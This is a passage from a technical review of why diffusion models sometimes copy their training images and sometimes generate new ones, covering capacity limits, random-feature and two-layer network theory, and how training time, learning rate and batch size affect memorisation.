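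The two-example case shows the change from one kind of model to the other. Put one component at −1 and one at +1, each with variance s². The ideal denoiser for this mixture is

D(z, σ) = [s²z + σ² · tanh(z/(s² + σ²))] / (s² + σ²)

The model's samples form two bell curves of width s around the training examples. When s is zero, the formula becomes tanh(z/σ²) and the training loss is at its lowest. Fixing s at 1 would prevent copying. Fixing both means at zero would also prevent it, because the mixture would then always peak at zero. A single component with a free mean and variance produces the standard normal distribution. To copy both examples exactly, the model needs two free means and variances that can shrink to zero.

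The general denoiser in the July 2026 version of Wang and colleagues' paper has adjustable means and variances. When K equals N, it would include the copying denoiser as a limiting case. The theorems are for the case where the means are zero and the variances are 1. This restriction makes the problem solvable but also removes memorisation from it.

A mixture with M components, where M is less than N, can still memorise by storing M of the training examples exactly and leaving out the rest. Every sample it generates is then a copy, even though it cannot represent the empirically optimal denoiser. Training may not reach this solution, however, because its loss can be high. If the training examples are −1 and +1 and the model stores only +1, its denoiser always returns +1. The squared error is 0 for one example and 4 for the other, an average of 2, which is ten times the loss of the linear denoiser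 at σ = 0.5.

Buchanan and colleagues propose that a trained model will copy its training data when storing as many examples as it can gives a lower training loss than the true distribution does. Storing most of the examples can be enough, because only the few left out have large errors. The researchers tested this by training mixtures of different sizes on data from Gaussian clusters. At least half of the samples were copies once the number of components, M, reached about four fifths of the number of training examples, N. In this setting, models begin to memorise well before they have enough components to fit the whole training set. A model that cannot represent isolated points is therefore better protected against memorising than one that can represent them but cannot reach the exact minimum of the loss.

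The number of parameters also does not determine whether a model can copy. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* analyses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The units have no biases, the learned constants that most networks add to each unit's input. When there are at least as many units as training examples and the examples point in sufficiently different directions, the loss has a local minimum where each example is stored, up to a scale factor, in the weights of one unit. The researchers trained such a network on five CelebA faces and could see the faces in its weights. Networks that had stored their examples generated duplicates of training images.

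However, the same solution does not copy the examples −1 and +1. One unit stores +1 and handles positive inputs, the other stores −1 and handles negative ones, and together they return z/(1 + σ²), which is again the linear denoiser. Without biases, the output of a network of this kind can only follow one straight line from the origin to the right and another to the left, and the best slope on both sides is 1/(1 + σ²). Even with a million hidden units, it would generate the standard normal distribution from these two examples. Biases would let the network bend at points other than zero and so approximate the tanh curve, serving the same purpose in this example as free means in a mixture.

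### Networks that can copy but do not always

If no setting of a model's parameters produces isolated points, the model cannot memorise, however small the training set and however long the training. The restricted model of Wang and colleagues certainly has this limit. But a network that could copy its training data may still learn a different function.

In an example with the same two points, Chen trained ReLU networks with biases to fit the exact score of the noisy training data at a fixed noise level. He used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages sharp bends in the learned function. Converted to a denoiser, the learned score was close to a straight line through zero with slope 1/(1 − δ), cut off at −1 and +1. Here δ is between 0 and 1, and stronger weight decay makes it smaller.

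This small change alters what a sampler generates. Chen lets δ shrink in proportion to the noise, as δ = κσ with κ constant. A noisy point closer to zero than 1 − δ then ends up at z/(1 − δ), between the two training examples. A point farther out ends up exactly at −1 or +1. With κ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the slope at zero is 1.25, compared with 100 for the copying denoiser. Yet the training loss is about 0.00009, about a hundredth of the linear denoiser's 0.0099. Almost no noisy training points land near zero when the noise is this low, so the network's output there barely affects the loss.

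The new samples are rare, though, in the cases that Chen's theorem covers. The theorem shows that functions of this shape are nearly the smoothest possible for a given small error, and its limit on the error implies that κ is at least about 1.9. If we add noise to the training examples and then remove it with such a denoiser, at most about 3 per cent of the points start in the middle region, and the rest return to −1 or +1. Stronger smoothing would produce more new values but raise the training loss. The new values would all still lie between −1 and +1, while the standard normal distribution has 32 per cent of its probability outside that interval. A network with enough capacity to copy can therefore produce something new and still be far from the underlying distribution.

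The effect also occurs without weight decay. Chen trained networks without it on points evenly spaced around a circle. The networks' samples filled in nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, forming a polygon that came closer to the circle with more points.

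## How much capacity memorising takes

A network that can copy ten training examples may be unable to copy ten thousand. Yoon and colleagues use this limit to argue that a diffusion model generalises because it fails to memorise, which happens once the training set is large and the network comparatively narrow. Their explanation doesn't rely on any special property of images or U-Nets. It predicts that every network has a largest training set it can copy, and that a bigger network can copy a bigger set.

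### The largest set a network can copy

Gu and colleagues measured this size for U-Nets on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on random subsets of different sizes and looked for the largest subset at which 90 per cent of the generated images were copies by the distance-ratio test. They trained most of the networks for 40,000 passes through the data, ten times the usual number, which gave them a good chance of approaching the minimum of the loss. For the standard network, 92 per cent of the generated images were copies after training on 1,000 images, 61 per cent after 2,000 and about 10 per cent after 5,000, so its limit was about 1,000.

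The limit rose to about 5,000 images when the researchers widened the network from 128 to 320 channels (the filters in each layer). The wide network had 219 million parameters, and since the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, the standard network had about 35 million. At the limit, both networks had roughly 35,000 to 44,000 parameters for each image, or between 11 and 14 for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image. The small U-Net that Majhi and Bagchi trained on 100 images fits this pattern. It had 39,000 parameters per image, and 97 per cent of its outputs were copies. If the same rate held for larger sets, a network would need about two billion parameters to copy all of CIFAR-10.

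Classifiers need far less capacity than diffusion models to memorise their training data. Gu and colleagues point out that a classifier with fewer than 25 million parameters can fit the labels of almost all 1.28 million images in ImageNet. But a label that picks one of 1,000 classes contains only about ten bits, much less than a picture.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how many images a network can memorise. Adding layers raised this limit at first and then lowered it, and a deep network with 138 million parameters could copy only between 1,000 and 2,000 images. Some design details that hardly change the network's size also affected memorisation. Trained on the same 1,000 images, a U-Net variant called NCSN++ produced copies about 45 per cent of the time, half the standard network's rate.

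Smaller images were easier to copy. The limit rose from about 1,000 images at 32 by 32 pixels to just over 4,000 at 16 by 16, and about 8,000 at 8 by 8. At the two larger sizes, the training set at the limit contains about three million numbers, as we would expect if the network had a fixed amount of storage. At 8 by 8 it contains only half as many, so storage cannot be the whole explanation. The variety of the images made little difference. Mixing ImageNet's dogs, which span 123 subclasses, into a set of dog pictures lowered the limit only slightly.

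Training choices can also reduce how much a network of a given size copies. Weight decay had almost no effect at the lowest settings, but on 2,000 images a setting of 0.01 reduced copying from 61 to 36 per cent, and 0.05 nearly eliminated it.

Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they continued training Stable Diffusion on 400 photographs. With the prompt "a picture" for every photograph, 22 per cent of the generated images were copies when training could change the whole U-Net. They also tried LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank. At rank 16 none of the generated images were copies, and at rank 1,024 fewer than 1 per cent were. The network was the same size in every case, so the difference came from how far training could change its weights.

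### Labels that contain no information

When Gu and colleagues gave the network a class label along with each noisy image, copying increased. To test whether the labels helped by describing the images, they replaced them with random ones, and copying stayed at about the same level.

The amount of copying depended on how many different labels there were. With 5,000 training images and a single label for all of them, about 10 per cent of the outputs were copies. With 1,000 random labels, each shared by about five images, the rate exceeded 90 per cent. The researchers then gave each of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 its own label and trained the 56-million-parameter network of Karras and colleagues. This network had made no copies in 10,000 samples when trained without labels, but with them more than 65 per cent of its outputs were copies.

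Labels help for the same reason captions do. When only one training image has a given label, the best estimate is always that image, so the network only has to map each label to its image. It doesn't need to identify which of 50,000 images a noisy point came from, or switch abruptly from one image to another as the point moves.

The result also casts doubt on the idea that the unlabelled network was too small to store the images. Its 56 million parameters amount to about 1,100 per image, fewer than the 3,072 numbers in each image. With labels, which add some parameters, this was enough to store recognisable copies of most of the training set. The harder part of copying without labels seems to be representing a function that picks out the right image from the noise.

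### Why the copying denoiser needs a larger network

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analyse this difficulty in *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models*. They first work out how strongly the training loss favours copying. The true score has a higher loss than the copying score, and by the split of the training loss described earlier, the difference is the average squared distance between the two scores at the noisy training points.

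At low noise, the distance between the copying score and the true score is very large. When we add noise σε to an example, the copying score points back to the example, and its squared length is about n/σ². The true score is much smaller because the underlying density is smooth. For standard Gaussian data with n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, the squared length is about 307,000 for the copying score and 3,000 for the true score. Ye and colleagues prove that for data in well-separated clusters, the difference stays of order n/σ² at low noise unless the number of examples grows exponentially with n. A flexible network with a good training method will therefore tend towards copying.

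They then construct a network to represent each score. The number of parameters grows in proportion to N, apart from logarithmic factors, for the copying score, and does not depend on N for the true score. These sizes are sufficient, but the theorem does not rule out a smaller network that copies, so it does not establish the abstract's conclusion that copying requires a network that grows with the data. Nor does it establish that the true score of photographs is easier to represent, because its bound on the network size for the true score grows exponentially with the dimension. For CIFAR-sized data with a density smooth enough to have two derivatives, halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by 2 to the power 768.

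The argument from steepness is more convincing. Midway between two training examples a distance D apart, with all others far away, the copying denoiser has a slope of D²/(4σ²). In the earlier example, D was 2 and σ was 0.1, which gives a slope of 100. A network that copies thousands of images has to switch this sharply between many pairs of them, while the ideal denoiser for a bell curve never has a slope above 1. Weight decay penalises steep functions, which would explain why it reduced copying so much in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

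In tests on artificial data with eight clusters, Ye and colleagues found that extra width could help or harm, depending on the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, wider networks modelled the true distribution better, and strong weight decay made them worse. With 3,200 examples, wide networks and networks with little weight decay copied heavily from the training data and modelled the distribution badly.

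Diffusion models trained on ImageNet kept improving as they grew, as Vastola (2025) points out in *Generalization Through Variance*. This is consistent with larger networks being more likely to memorise, because a model far too small to copy its training set can use additional capacity to fit the underlying distribution. At 40,000 parameters per image, copying ImageNet would take about 50 billion parameters, and one of the leading ImageNet models that Vastola describes has 296 million.

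Ye and colleagues also tried reducing capacity after training. They trained a transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed the 20 per cent of its attention heads (the units that combine information from different patches of an image) that contributed least at low noise, and trained it a little further. Copying fell only slightly, from 74 to 69 per cent. Removing heads at random lowered it slightly more, to 67 per cent, but gave worse images.

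### When storing part of the data wins

Buchanan and colleagues predict that a mixture denoiser too small to store all N examples will still copy M of them when this gives a lower training loss than the true distribution does. They calculate both losses for data in well-separated clusters to find where copying starts to give the lower loss. Each cluster is a Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction.

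At low noise, the true denoiser can tell which cluster a noisy example came from, but not exactly where in the cluster the example was. Its average squared error exceeds that of the copying denoiser by about

n · s²σ² / (s² + σ²)

A denoiser that has stored M examples does as well as the copying denoiser on those. For any other example, it returns a stored example from the same cluster or a blend of several. Two random members of a cluster are a squared distance of 2ns² apart on average, and a blend of many members is only about ns² away. Averaged over all N examples, the excess error is therefore

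C · (1 − M/N) · n · s²

where C is between 1 and 2. Suppose there are 200 examples, σ equals s, and C is 2. The true denoiser's excess is then 0.5ns². Storing 140 examples gives 0.6ns², which is worse, but storing 160 gives 0.4ns², which is better. The switch comes at 150, or three quarters of the training set. At a tenth of that noise level, the true denoiser makes much smaller errors, and the switch comes at 99.5 per cent. The overall switch point therefore depends on how much weight the loss gives to each noise level, but for a given weighting it is always the same fraction of N.

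The experiments confirmed this proportionality: the switch point stayed at about four fifths of N across different dimensions, numbers of clusters and training sets. In held-out settings, the typical error in the predicted fraction was below 1.5 percentage points. However, the researchers had chosen the weighting of the noise levels to match other experiments, rather than taking it from the training loss. The theory therefore explains the proportionality to N better than it explains the value of four fifths.

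They saw the same kind of switch in artificial pictures of clothing, where each garment had a fixed shape and a random colour. These pictures follow a mixture of low-rank Gaussians, the kind of distribution Wang and colleagues assume.

Yoon and colleagues' claim therefore needs qualifying. When M is 90 per cent of N, a mixture denoiser fails to memorise a tenth of its training set, but nearly every sample it generates may still be a copy of an example it did memorise.

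### An exact solution for random features

The mixture denoisers have a formula designed for clustered data. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2026) studies a more general network. Its first layer has fixed random weights and turns the noisy point into F numbers, called features. Training adjusts only the second layer, which combines the features into an estimate of the score. The loss is then quadratic in the trained weights, so we can find its minimum exactly.

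George and colleagues calculated the errors on training data and on new data when n, N and F are all large and stay in fixed proportions. The data follow a standard bell curve, in all n dimensions or within a subspace. The error on new data is small when F is much smaller than N, and rises rapidly as F approaches N. When F is much larger than N, the network fits the training data closely but does badly on new data, because it has learned something close to the copying score.

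So the switch in this model comes when features outnumber examples. Each feature has n trained weights, one for each output, so at that point the network has about one trained weight for every number in the training set. The mixture denoisers need a similar amount, since 0.8N components store 0.8 numbers for every number in the training set. Gu and colleagues' U-Nets needed more than ten times as many parameters, perhaps because a U-Net's parameters cannot serve simply as storage.

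In the random-feature network, repeated draws of noise also prevent harmless overfitting. When George and colleagues drew noise only once for each example, the network had N noisy points to fit, as in ordinary supervised learning. Its error on new data peaked when F equalled N and fell again in larger networks, a pattern known as double descent. With endless draws of noise, larger networks approached the copying score instead. Training usually adds fresh noise on every pass through the data, so long training is closer to this second case.

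The researchers also generated samples to check whether a score close to the copying score leads to copies. With 50 noise draws per example, samples often returned to a training example when F was larger than N, and never did when F was smaller. However, the researchers started the sampler from training examples with moderate noise added. The test therefore shows that the network pulls nearby points back to a training example, which is easier than reaching one from pure noise. In U-Nets trained on small pictures of clothing, copying rose with more parameters per image and, in over-parameterised networks, with more noise draws, as the theory predicts.

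### Conditions that describe the example

Unlike Gu and colleagues' random labels, a caption carries information about the image, as does a blurred photograph that a model has to sharpen. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) extends the random-feature theory to models that receive such conditions. Each training example has its own condition, so the best fit for that condition is that one example, and a wide enough network can bring the training loss close to zero.

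In their data, the condition explains part of an example's variance in some directions and leaves a variance of v unexplained. When features and examples both far outnumber dimensions, the average squared error on the training data in each direction is

σ²ρv / (σ² + ρv)

Here ρ measures how little the network has fitted the particular training examples. It falls from 1 towards 0 as the ratio of features to examples grows, and does not depend on the condition. A more informative condition reduces v, which lowers the error at every width. Kim and Lee conclude that informative conditions cause memorisation in smaller networks.

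Part of this effect depends on how memorisation is defined. At σ = 0.5, a wide network with ρ = 0.1 and an uninformative condition (v = 1) has an error of 0.071. The ideal denoiser, for which ρ is 1, has the same error if the condition leaves only a tenth of the variance unexplained. The wide network reaches this error by fitting its training examples, while the ideal denoiser reaches it without learning anything about them, because the condition nearly determines the image. Kim and Lee acknowledge that in their model of sharpening, the effect would vanish if they measured memorisation relative to the ideal denoiser. They use the absolute error because people judge a copy by its resemblance to the whole image.

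The theory makes a more distinctive prediction for conditions the network has not seen. Once features outnumber examples, widening the network improves its average answer but makes its answers less varied. In the limit of infinite width, the network returns the same estimate for a given condition, whatever the noisy image. Kim and Lee call this malign generalisation.

The same behaviour appeared in U-Nets trained to enlarge portraits to 32 by 32 pixels. When the condition was an 8-by-8 version of a training portrait, the network returned that portrait. When it was an 8-by-8 version of a new portrait, the network generated a new face that matched it, but the face was almost identical whatever the starting noise. With 2-by-2 conditions, the faces varied. In all but one setting, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the images generated for new conditions were copies. Testing only new conditions would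 therefore have missed most of the memorisation.

### How a network stores examples

These theories predict when a network will copy, but they say little about how it stores the images. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* answers this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in which training adjusts both layers. As described earlier, such a network can store each training example in the weights of one unit. Without weight decay, its output for a noisy version z of example xᵢ is then approximately

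[xᵢᵀz / (‖xᵢ‖² + σ²)] · xᵢ

The unit computes how much of its stored example the noisy image contains and returns that multiple of the example. The other units return almost nothing under the theory's assumption that their examples point in opposing directions. Only the noise along xᵢ gets through, so the average squared error is less than σ², however many pixels the image has. For a CIFAR-sized image at σ = 0.2, the noise has a squared length of about 123, and the remaining error is below 0.04.

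In the general theorem, the training examples are divided into clusters, and each cluster is assigned some of the hidden units. The loss has a local minimum where each cluster's units hold its principal directions, much as in the low-rank theory. If a cluster has many varied examples and few units, these directions describe what the examples have in common. If it contains a single example, its only principal direction is the example itself, so the same operation that learns common features in a larger cluster memorises the example.

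This also explains how a single network can both memorise and generalise. A hundred copies of one photograph still have only one principal direction, so one unit can store the photograph while other units learn the general features of well-sampled clusters. When the researchers trained a network on data with duplicates, they found both kinds of unit. Memorisation may therefore depend on how capacity compares with the number of distinct examples in each part of the data. Yoon and colleagues had similarly suggested that a model might memorise some classes while generalising on others.

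The theorem requires every pair of cluster centres to be at an angle of more than 90 degrees, which is possible for at most n + 1 points in n dimensions. For CIFAR-sized images, the proof can therefore cover no more than 3,073 stored examples. It also treats one noise level at a time and does not prove that training reaches this minimum. The researchers report that similar structures appear when they relax the condition on angles.

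There is indirect evidence for the same mechanism in large networks. If one unit stores an example, a copy of that example should activate a few units strongly, whereas a new image should activate many units moderately. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a test based on the spread of the activations identified 96 per cent of 500 memorised images while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of 500 others. This agrees with the prediction, but it does not locate any stored picture in the network's weights.

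### How much of the gap this fills

Wang and colleagues could not explain memorisation because no setting of their low-rank denoiser produces copies. A random-feature network can approach the copying score if it is wide enough, and George and colleagues solved this model for data from a single low-rank Gaussian, the simplest case in the low-rank theory. The ReLU network learns principal directions when it has few units and can store examples when it has many. These two-layer networks memorise because copying gives a lower training loss and additional units make it possible.

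The explanation does not carry over fully to a U-Net, because both theories treat each noise level separately, while a U-Net uses the same weights for all of them. More importantly, a limit on capacity cannot explain why a network with enough capacity to copy stops copying. The 54-million-parameter U-Net that Wang and colleagues trained on artificial data stopped copying at about 360 examples per subspace when the intrinsic dimension was 6, even though it still had tens of thousands of parameters for each example. With similar numbers of parameters per example, Gu and colleagues' networks copied nearly all of their training images, which were far more complicated.

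The experiment with unique labels supports the same conclusion, because a network that could store most of CIFAR-10 made no detectable copies without the labels. The length of training also matters. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) found that heavily over-parameterised models generalised for a time before they began to copy.

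## Why over-parameterised networks generalise before they memorise

Training starts from random weights and changes them slightly at each step, so even a network with enough capacity to copy its training set does not copy it at first. Training can stop long before the network reaches the copying denoiser. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before copying appears grows in proportion to the size of the training set.

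### A window between learning and copying

In one experiment, U-Nets were trained on between 128 and 32,768 CelebA portraits, reduced to greyscale at 32 by 32 pixels. At each of 40 points during training, 10,000 generated pictures were scored for quality by FID and checked for copies with the distance-ratio test. A network with 4 million parameters took about 100,000 steps to reach its best quality, regardless of the number of portraits. Copying began at about 300 steps per portrait, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 portraits. The network trained on 1,024 portraits made no copies at step 190,000, but by step 1.62 million, 47 per cent of its pictures were copies.

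Between these two times, the network generates good, new pictures. Only the second time depends on N, the number of training images, so the interval widens as N grows. Based on the measured rates, the two times coincide at about 330 images, and with fewer, the network starts copying before it can generate good faces. With 32,768 images, copying should begin near step 10 million. The longest run on that set lasted 11 million steps, and at the end the network's error on new images was still close to its error on training images.

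Larger networks learned sooner and also copied sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues compared networks with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, each twice as wide as the one before. Doubling the width halved both the time to make good pictures and the time to start copying training images. The largest network made good pictures after about 47,000 steps and the smallest after about 190,000. The window between learning and copying opened at about the same training set size for all three.

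The researchers combine these results in a map with N on one axis and P on the other. In the region with the fewest images, the network is already copying by the time its pictures are good. In the region with the most images, it lacks the capacity to copy, however long it trains. In the wide region between, the outcome depends on when training stops. The researchers drew the boundary of the copying region at one, three and eight times the training needed for good pictures, and it moved to larger training sets as training lengthened. With unlimited training, they expect the boundary to reach the capacity limit, which Gu and colleagues had approached by training for 40,000 passes through the data.

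This may explain why Wang and colleagues' U-Net stopped copying once it had enough artificial examples, although it had ample capacity to store them. It may not have trained for long enough to memorise that many. If so, the number of examples needed to stop the copying should rise when the same network trains for longer.

### The effect of repetition

The delay may have a simpler explanation. Each training step used at most 512 images, so a network with ten times as many training images trained on each one a tenth as often. If a network copies an image after training on it a fixed number of times, the delay must grow with the number of training images. For a delay of 300 steps for each image in the training set, that fixed number would be about 150,000.

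To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 512 portraits and used the whole training set at every step, so after a given number of steps every network had seen each of its images equally often. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images, so a network with 512 portraits had to see each one about four times as often as a network with 128. They found the same scaling in a small network trained on up to 4,096 artificial examples, and when they replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, the usual method for diffusion models, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With Adam, networks reached both stages in far fewer steps.

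### Why broad structure comes first

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two times with the random-feature network that George and colleagues had solved for unlimited training. Training adjusts only the weights that combine its F features, so the loss is a quadratic bowl in those weights. We can choose directions in the space of weights that do not affect one another. Along a direction where the bowl has curvature λ, let a be the distance from the bottom. The loss is λa²/2 and its slope is λa, so gradient descent with very small steps gives

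a(t) = a(0) · exp(−λt)

The network therefore takes a time of about 1/λ to learn that direction. A direction with a hundredth of another's curvature takes a hundred times as long to learn.

The curvatures depend on how strongly the features vary together over the noisy training points. When F is larger than N, and both are much larger than the data dimension n, the curvatures that matter fall into two groups. The first group has n large values, which do not depend on N, and its directions carry the overall shape of the distribution. The second has about N smaller values, and its directions carry the details of the particular training examples. Leaving out a small constant, and in suitable units, the smaller values lie between

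(√(F/N) − 1)² and (√(F/N) + 1)²

If F is much larger than N, both limits are close to F/N, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the curvatures and doubles the delay. Nearer the capacity limit, the delay grows faster than the number of examples. With 6,400 features, going from 400 examples to 1,600 lowers the smallest curvature from 9 to 1, so the slowest direction takes nine times as long with four times the data.

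*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* reaches a similar result for kernel methods, which describe networks so wide that training hardly moves any single weight. The argument starts from the fact that the loss is an average over N examples. Something that all faces share affects every term in this average, and adding more faces does not weaken it. By contrast, the copying denoiser has a small region around each training example in which it pulls every point towards that example. When the noise is low, only that example's noisy versions land there, and they make up 1/N of the loss. The paper shows that learning this pull completely takes a time of at least

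constant × N/σ^ν

Here ν is 1 for a standard ReLU network and 2 for random features. Halving the noise level therefore doubles the bound for the ReLU network and quadruples it for random features. This makes sense because the copying denoiser is steepest at low noise.

In September 2026, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, traced the slow directions to training on each image with many different draws of noise. With a single fixed draw per image, as in ordinary supervised learning, the slow group does not exist. Repeated noising creates the slow directions, but the number of draws per image, m, does not change how long they take to learn, which is consistent with the experiment in which repetition did not explain the delay. In their calculation, the curvatures are proportional to mN/n for broad structure and to m for image-specific detail, and a direction with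 curvature λ takes a time proportional to mN/(nλ) to learn. The m cancels in both cases, so broad structure takes a constant time and detail takes a time proportional to N/n.

They also tested whether these directions cause copying in a real U-Net. They trained one on 256 portraits with eight noise draws each, adding a penalty on the weights just strong enough to suppress the slow directions. With the penalty, the network made no copies over 10,000 steps, whereas about half of the samples were copies without it. The penalty did not increase the error on new images. The test was demanding because the sampler started from the same noise draws used in training, but it covered only one small training set.

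### Larger networks and text

A U-Net with 4 million parameters is small by current standards. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* repeated the experiment with networks of about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. At the rate Gu and colleagues measured, roughly 40,000 parameters per image, such a network could copy about 12,500 images. A lack of capacity therefore cannot explain why the networks trained on fewer images than that still generated new ones.

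All the networks generated new images first and began to copy later, at a time roughly proportional to N, the number of training images. After 262,144 steps, the share of copies ranged from 1 per cent for the largest training set to 100 per cent for the smaller ones. With 16,384 training images, FID reached its best value, 5.4, just before copying began, when none of the generated images were copies. The scaling was regular enough that the researchers could use runs on at most 2,048 images to predict the onset of copying for 16,384 images with an error of 12 per cent.

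The same law held for a text diffusion model, a transformer with 165 million parameters trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages of 256 characters each. This kind of model learns to fill in hidden characters rather than remove Gaussian noise. It first became better at predicting unseen text. Later, at a time proportional to the number of training passages, it began to reproduce them with a few wrong letters.

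In another experiment, they trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA portraits and compared their outputs from the same starting noise throughout training. The two networks generated nearly identical faces until copying began, then each moved towards its own training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had seen such close agreement only with far larger sets, but they had compared networks at the end of training. The early agreement between the two networks is strong evidence that a network can learn something general before it memorises. However, some of the faces the networks agreed on were not coherent as a whole.

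### What early stopping costs

Stopping training before the model starts copying prevents copies, but it cannot supply information that the training set lacks. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* measured this limitation with strings from an artificial grammar, where a computer can check whether each generated string obeys the rules. In one version, a starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for three levels, giving strings of eight symbols. There are 16 possible symbols at each level, and each has four equally likely expansions. Earlier work had shown that a network needs about 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 examples to learn all the rules.

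When the researchers trained a network on 256 strings, its output became valid only when it began to copy them. With 16,384 training strings, about 6 per cent of all valid strings, the network was breaking a rule in fewer than 15 per cent of its outputs well before it began to copy. In this case, stopping training early gave new strings that were nearly all valid.

The next experiment used a grammar with five levels and three expansions per symbol, which takes about 11,700 examples to learn, but trained the network on only 1,024. The network learned the rules for short groups of symbols but not the rules that connect distant parts of a string. Errors in those long-range rules fell only when the network began to copy its training strings. Yet until then, two networks trained on separate sets of 1,024 strings gave similar outputs. Both had learned a similar, incomplete version of the grammar,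 much as the two face networks generated similar faces that were not fully coherent.

### Large learning rates

So far we have assumed that training would reach the copying denoiser if it ran long enough. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) shows that training may be unable to settle there if the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, is too large.

The basic effect appears in a bowl with curvature h. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is 10 and η is 0.1, one step lands exactly at the bottom. If η is 0.21, the factor is −1.1, so each step overshoots the bottom and ends farther from it. Training can therefore settle only in a minimum whose curvature is at most 2/η.

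At low noise, the copying denoiser switches abruptly between training examples, and a network that represents it is at a very sharp minimum of the loss. Wu and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on one-dimensional data, cannot settle stably near the copying denoiser if the noise level σ is low enough and the learning rate η exceeds a constant times σ². The constant depends on the training examples and is smaller when there are more of them or they are further apart. For any fixed learning rate, the theorem applies when the noise is low enough.

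Their experiments agree with the theorem. When they trained a network on ten points in a plane with a learning rate of 0.05, its samples clustered around those points. With a learning rate of 2, the samples spread out like a bell curve fitted to the points. They reduced the number of training passes in inverse proportion to the learning rate, so that the networks would be comparably close to convergence. The best linear denoiser also generates a bell curve, so the large learning rate had prevented copying by keeping the learned function almost linear. A bell curve would be a poor result for more complicated data, and the researchers say their theory does not guarantee good samples.

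Learning rate is unlikely to be the main reason why large training sets prevent copying. Bonnaire and colleagues kept it fixed, and their networks still went from copying to generating new faces as the training set grew. The theorem also concerns where training can end, whereas networks generate good, new samples during a window before then.

### More data and more parameters

In May 2026, Marion and Wu published the most systematic comparison of these influences. They trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and also varied the learning rate and the number of images per step. They took memorisation to begin when the loss on new images separates from the training loss, and measured fidelity by the closest match between generated and real images before that point.

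More training images delayed the start of copying in proportion to their number, N, slowed the rise in copying afterwards and improved fidelity. More parameters made copying start earlier. By Bonnaire and colleagues' scaling, a network twice as wide trained on twice as many images would start to copy at the same step. But more parameters also improved fidelity. If generalisation depended only on the ratio of capacity to data, they would have reduced it.

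Higher learning rates also improved fidelity, and they delayed memorisation once the researchers adjusted for the larger steps. But the networks still began to copy training data at the highest rate tested, which was close to the point where training breaks down. The effect that Wu and colleagues described therefore delayed copying in these networks but did not prevent it.

The results for batch size, the number of images per step, are harder to reconcile with the earlier work. Marion and Wu found that, between 16 and 128 images per step, memorisation began proportionally sooner with larger batches. It began after a fixed number of passes through the data, as the simple repetition account predicts. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* instead reports that memorisation began after the same number of steps with small batches as with the full training set. The experiments used different networks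 and training methods, and the disagreement remains unexplained. Which result holds makes a large practical difference, because developers of large models use large batches and may go through their data only a few times.

Marion and Wu also found that model quality varies within the window. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the generated images moved closer to the real distribution, then farther away, then closer again, while the training loss was already low. They could not explain this and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. A developer who checks only for copies could therefore stop training while the images are farther from the real distribution.

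### Exact training curves

The loss on new images can separate from the training loss well before a model copies anything. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, August 2026) calculates training and test errors over time for very wide networks, with N proportional to the data dimension n. These networks could in principle represent the copying denoiser exactly.

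Early in training, over a time proportional to n, an over-parameterised network learns a linear denoiser from the covariance of its training set, starting with the directions of largest variance. Its error on new data is lowest in this phase. Over a time proportional to N, it also begins to form a narrow spike around each training example.

After much longer training, the spikes bring the training loss close to its minimum, but away from them the network loses what it had learned. Its estimate for a new noisy image is now the average of the data, so its squared error equals the full variance of the data. The network still does not copy training examples, because in high dimensions a sampler that starts from random noise almost never comes close enough to one to reach a spike. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for the early part of the phase.

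The network copies its training images only after training for longer than any fixed power of n. Given a new noisy image, it then outputs one of those training images instead of the average. The squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution is, on average, twice the variance, so the error on new data doubles.

Overfitting the loss and copying are therefore separate events, and Marion and Wu's onset times are for overfitting. In experiments, real networks also overfit before they copy. Bonnaire and colleagues saw copies appear only some time after the two losses had separated, and Kaiser and Kollmann found models that had overfitted their training loss but still generated new samples. The gap is much shorter in U-Nets than in this theory, since small U-Nets copy within a few million steps. The networks in the theory are also very limited generators, because before they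 start copying they can produce only a bell curve, whatever the training data look like.

### How much of the absence of copying is explained

Marion and Wu argue that why large diffusion models do not memorise is "largely resolved". Memorisation time grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so they conjecture that it exceeds any reasonable training budget for most practical models. Their experiments support the proportionality well for faces, small photographs and text, in networks from about a hundred thousand to 500 million parameters. At 300 steps per image, a training set of two billion pictures would delay copying for 600 billion steps.

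But that rate comes from a small network trained on greyscale faces, and other models copy far sooner. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 captioned pictures, in batches of 16. The researchers chose step 8,192 as the point to stop before memorisation. By then, the network had seen each picture about 16 times, compared with about 150,000 times in the greyscale-face experiment. Stable Diffusion had already learned to generate images, and each picture had its own caption, which makes copying easier. But large text-to-image models also train on captioned pictures, and 16 passes through a dataset is feasible. If memorisation depends on the number of passes, as in Marion and Wu's own results, the safety margin could be much smaller than the number of steps suggests.

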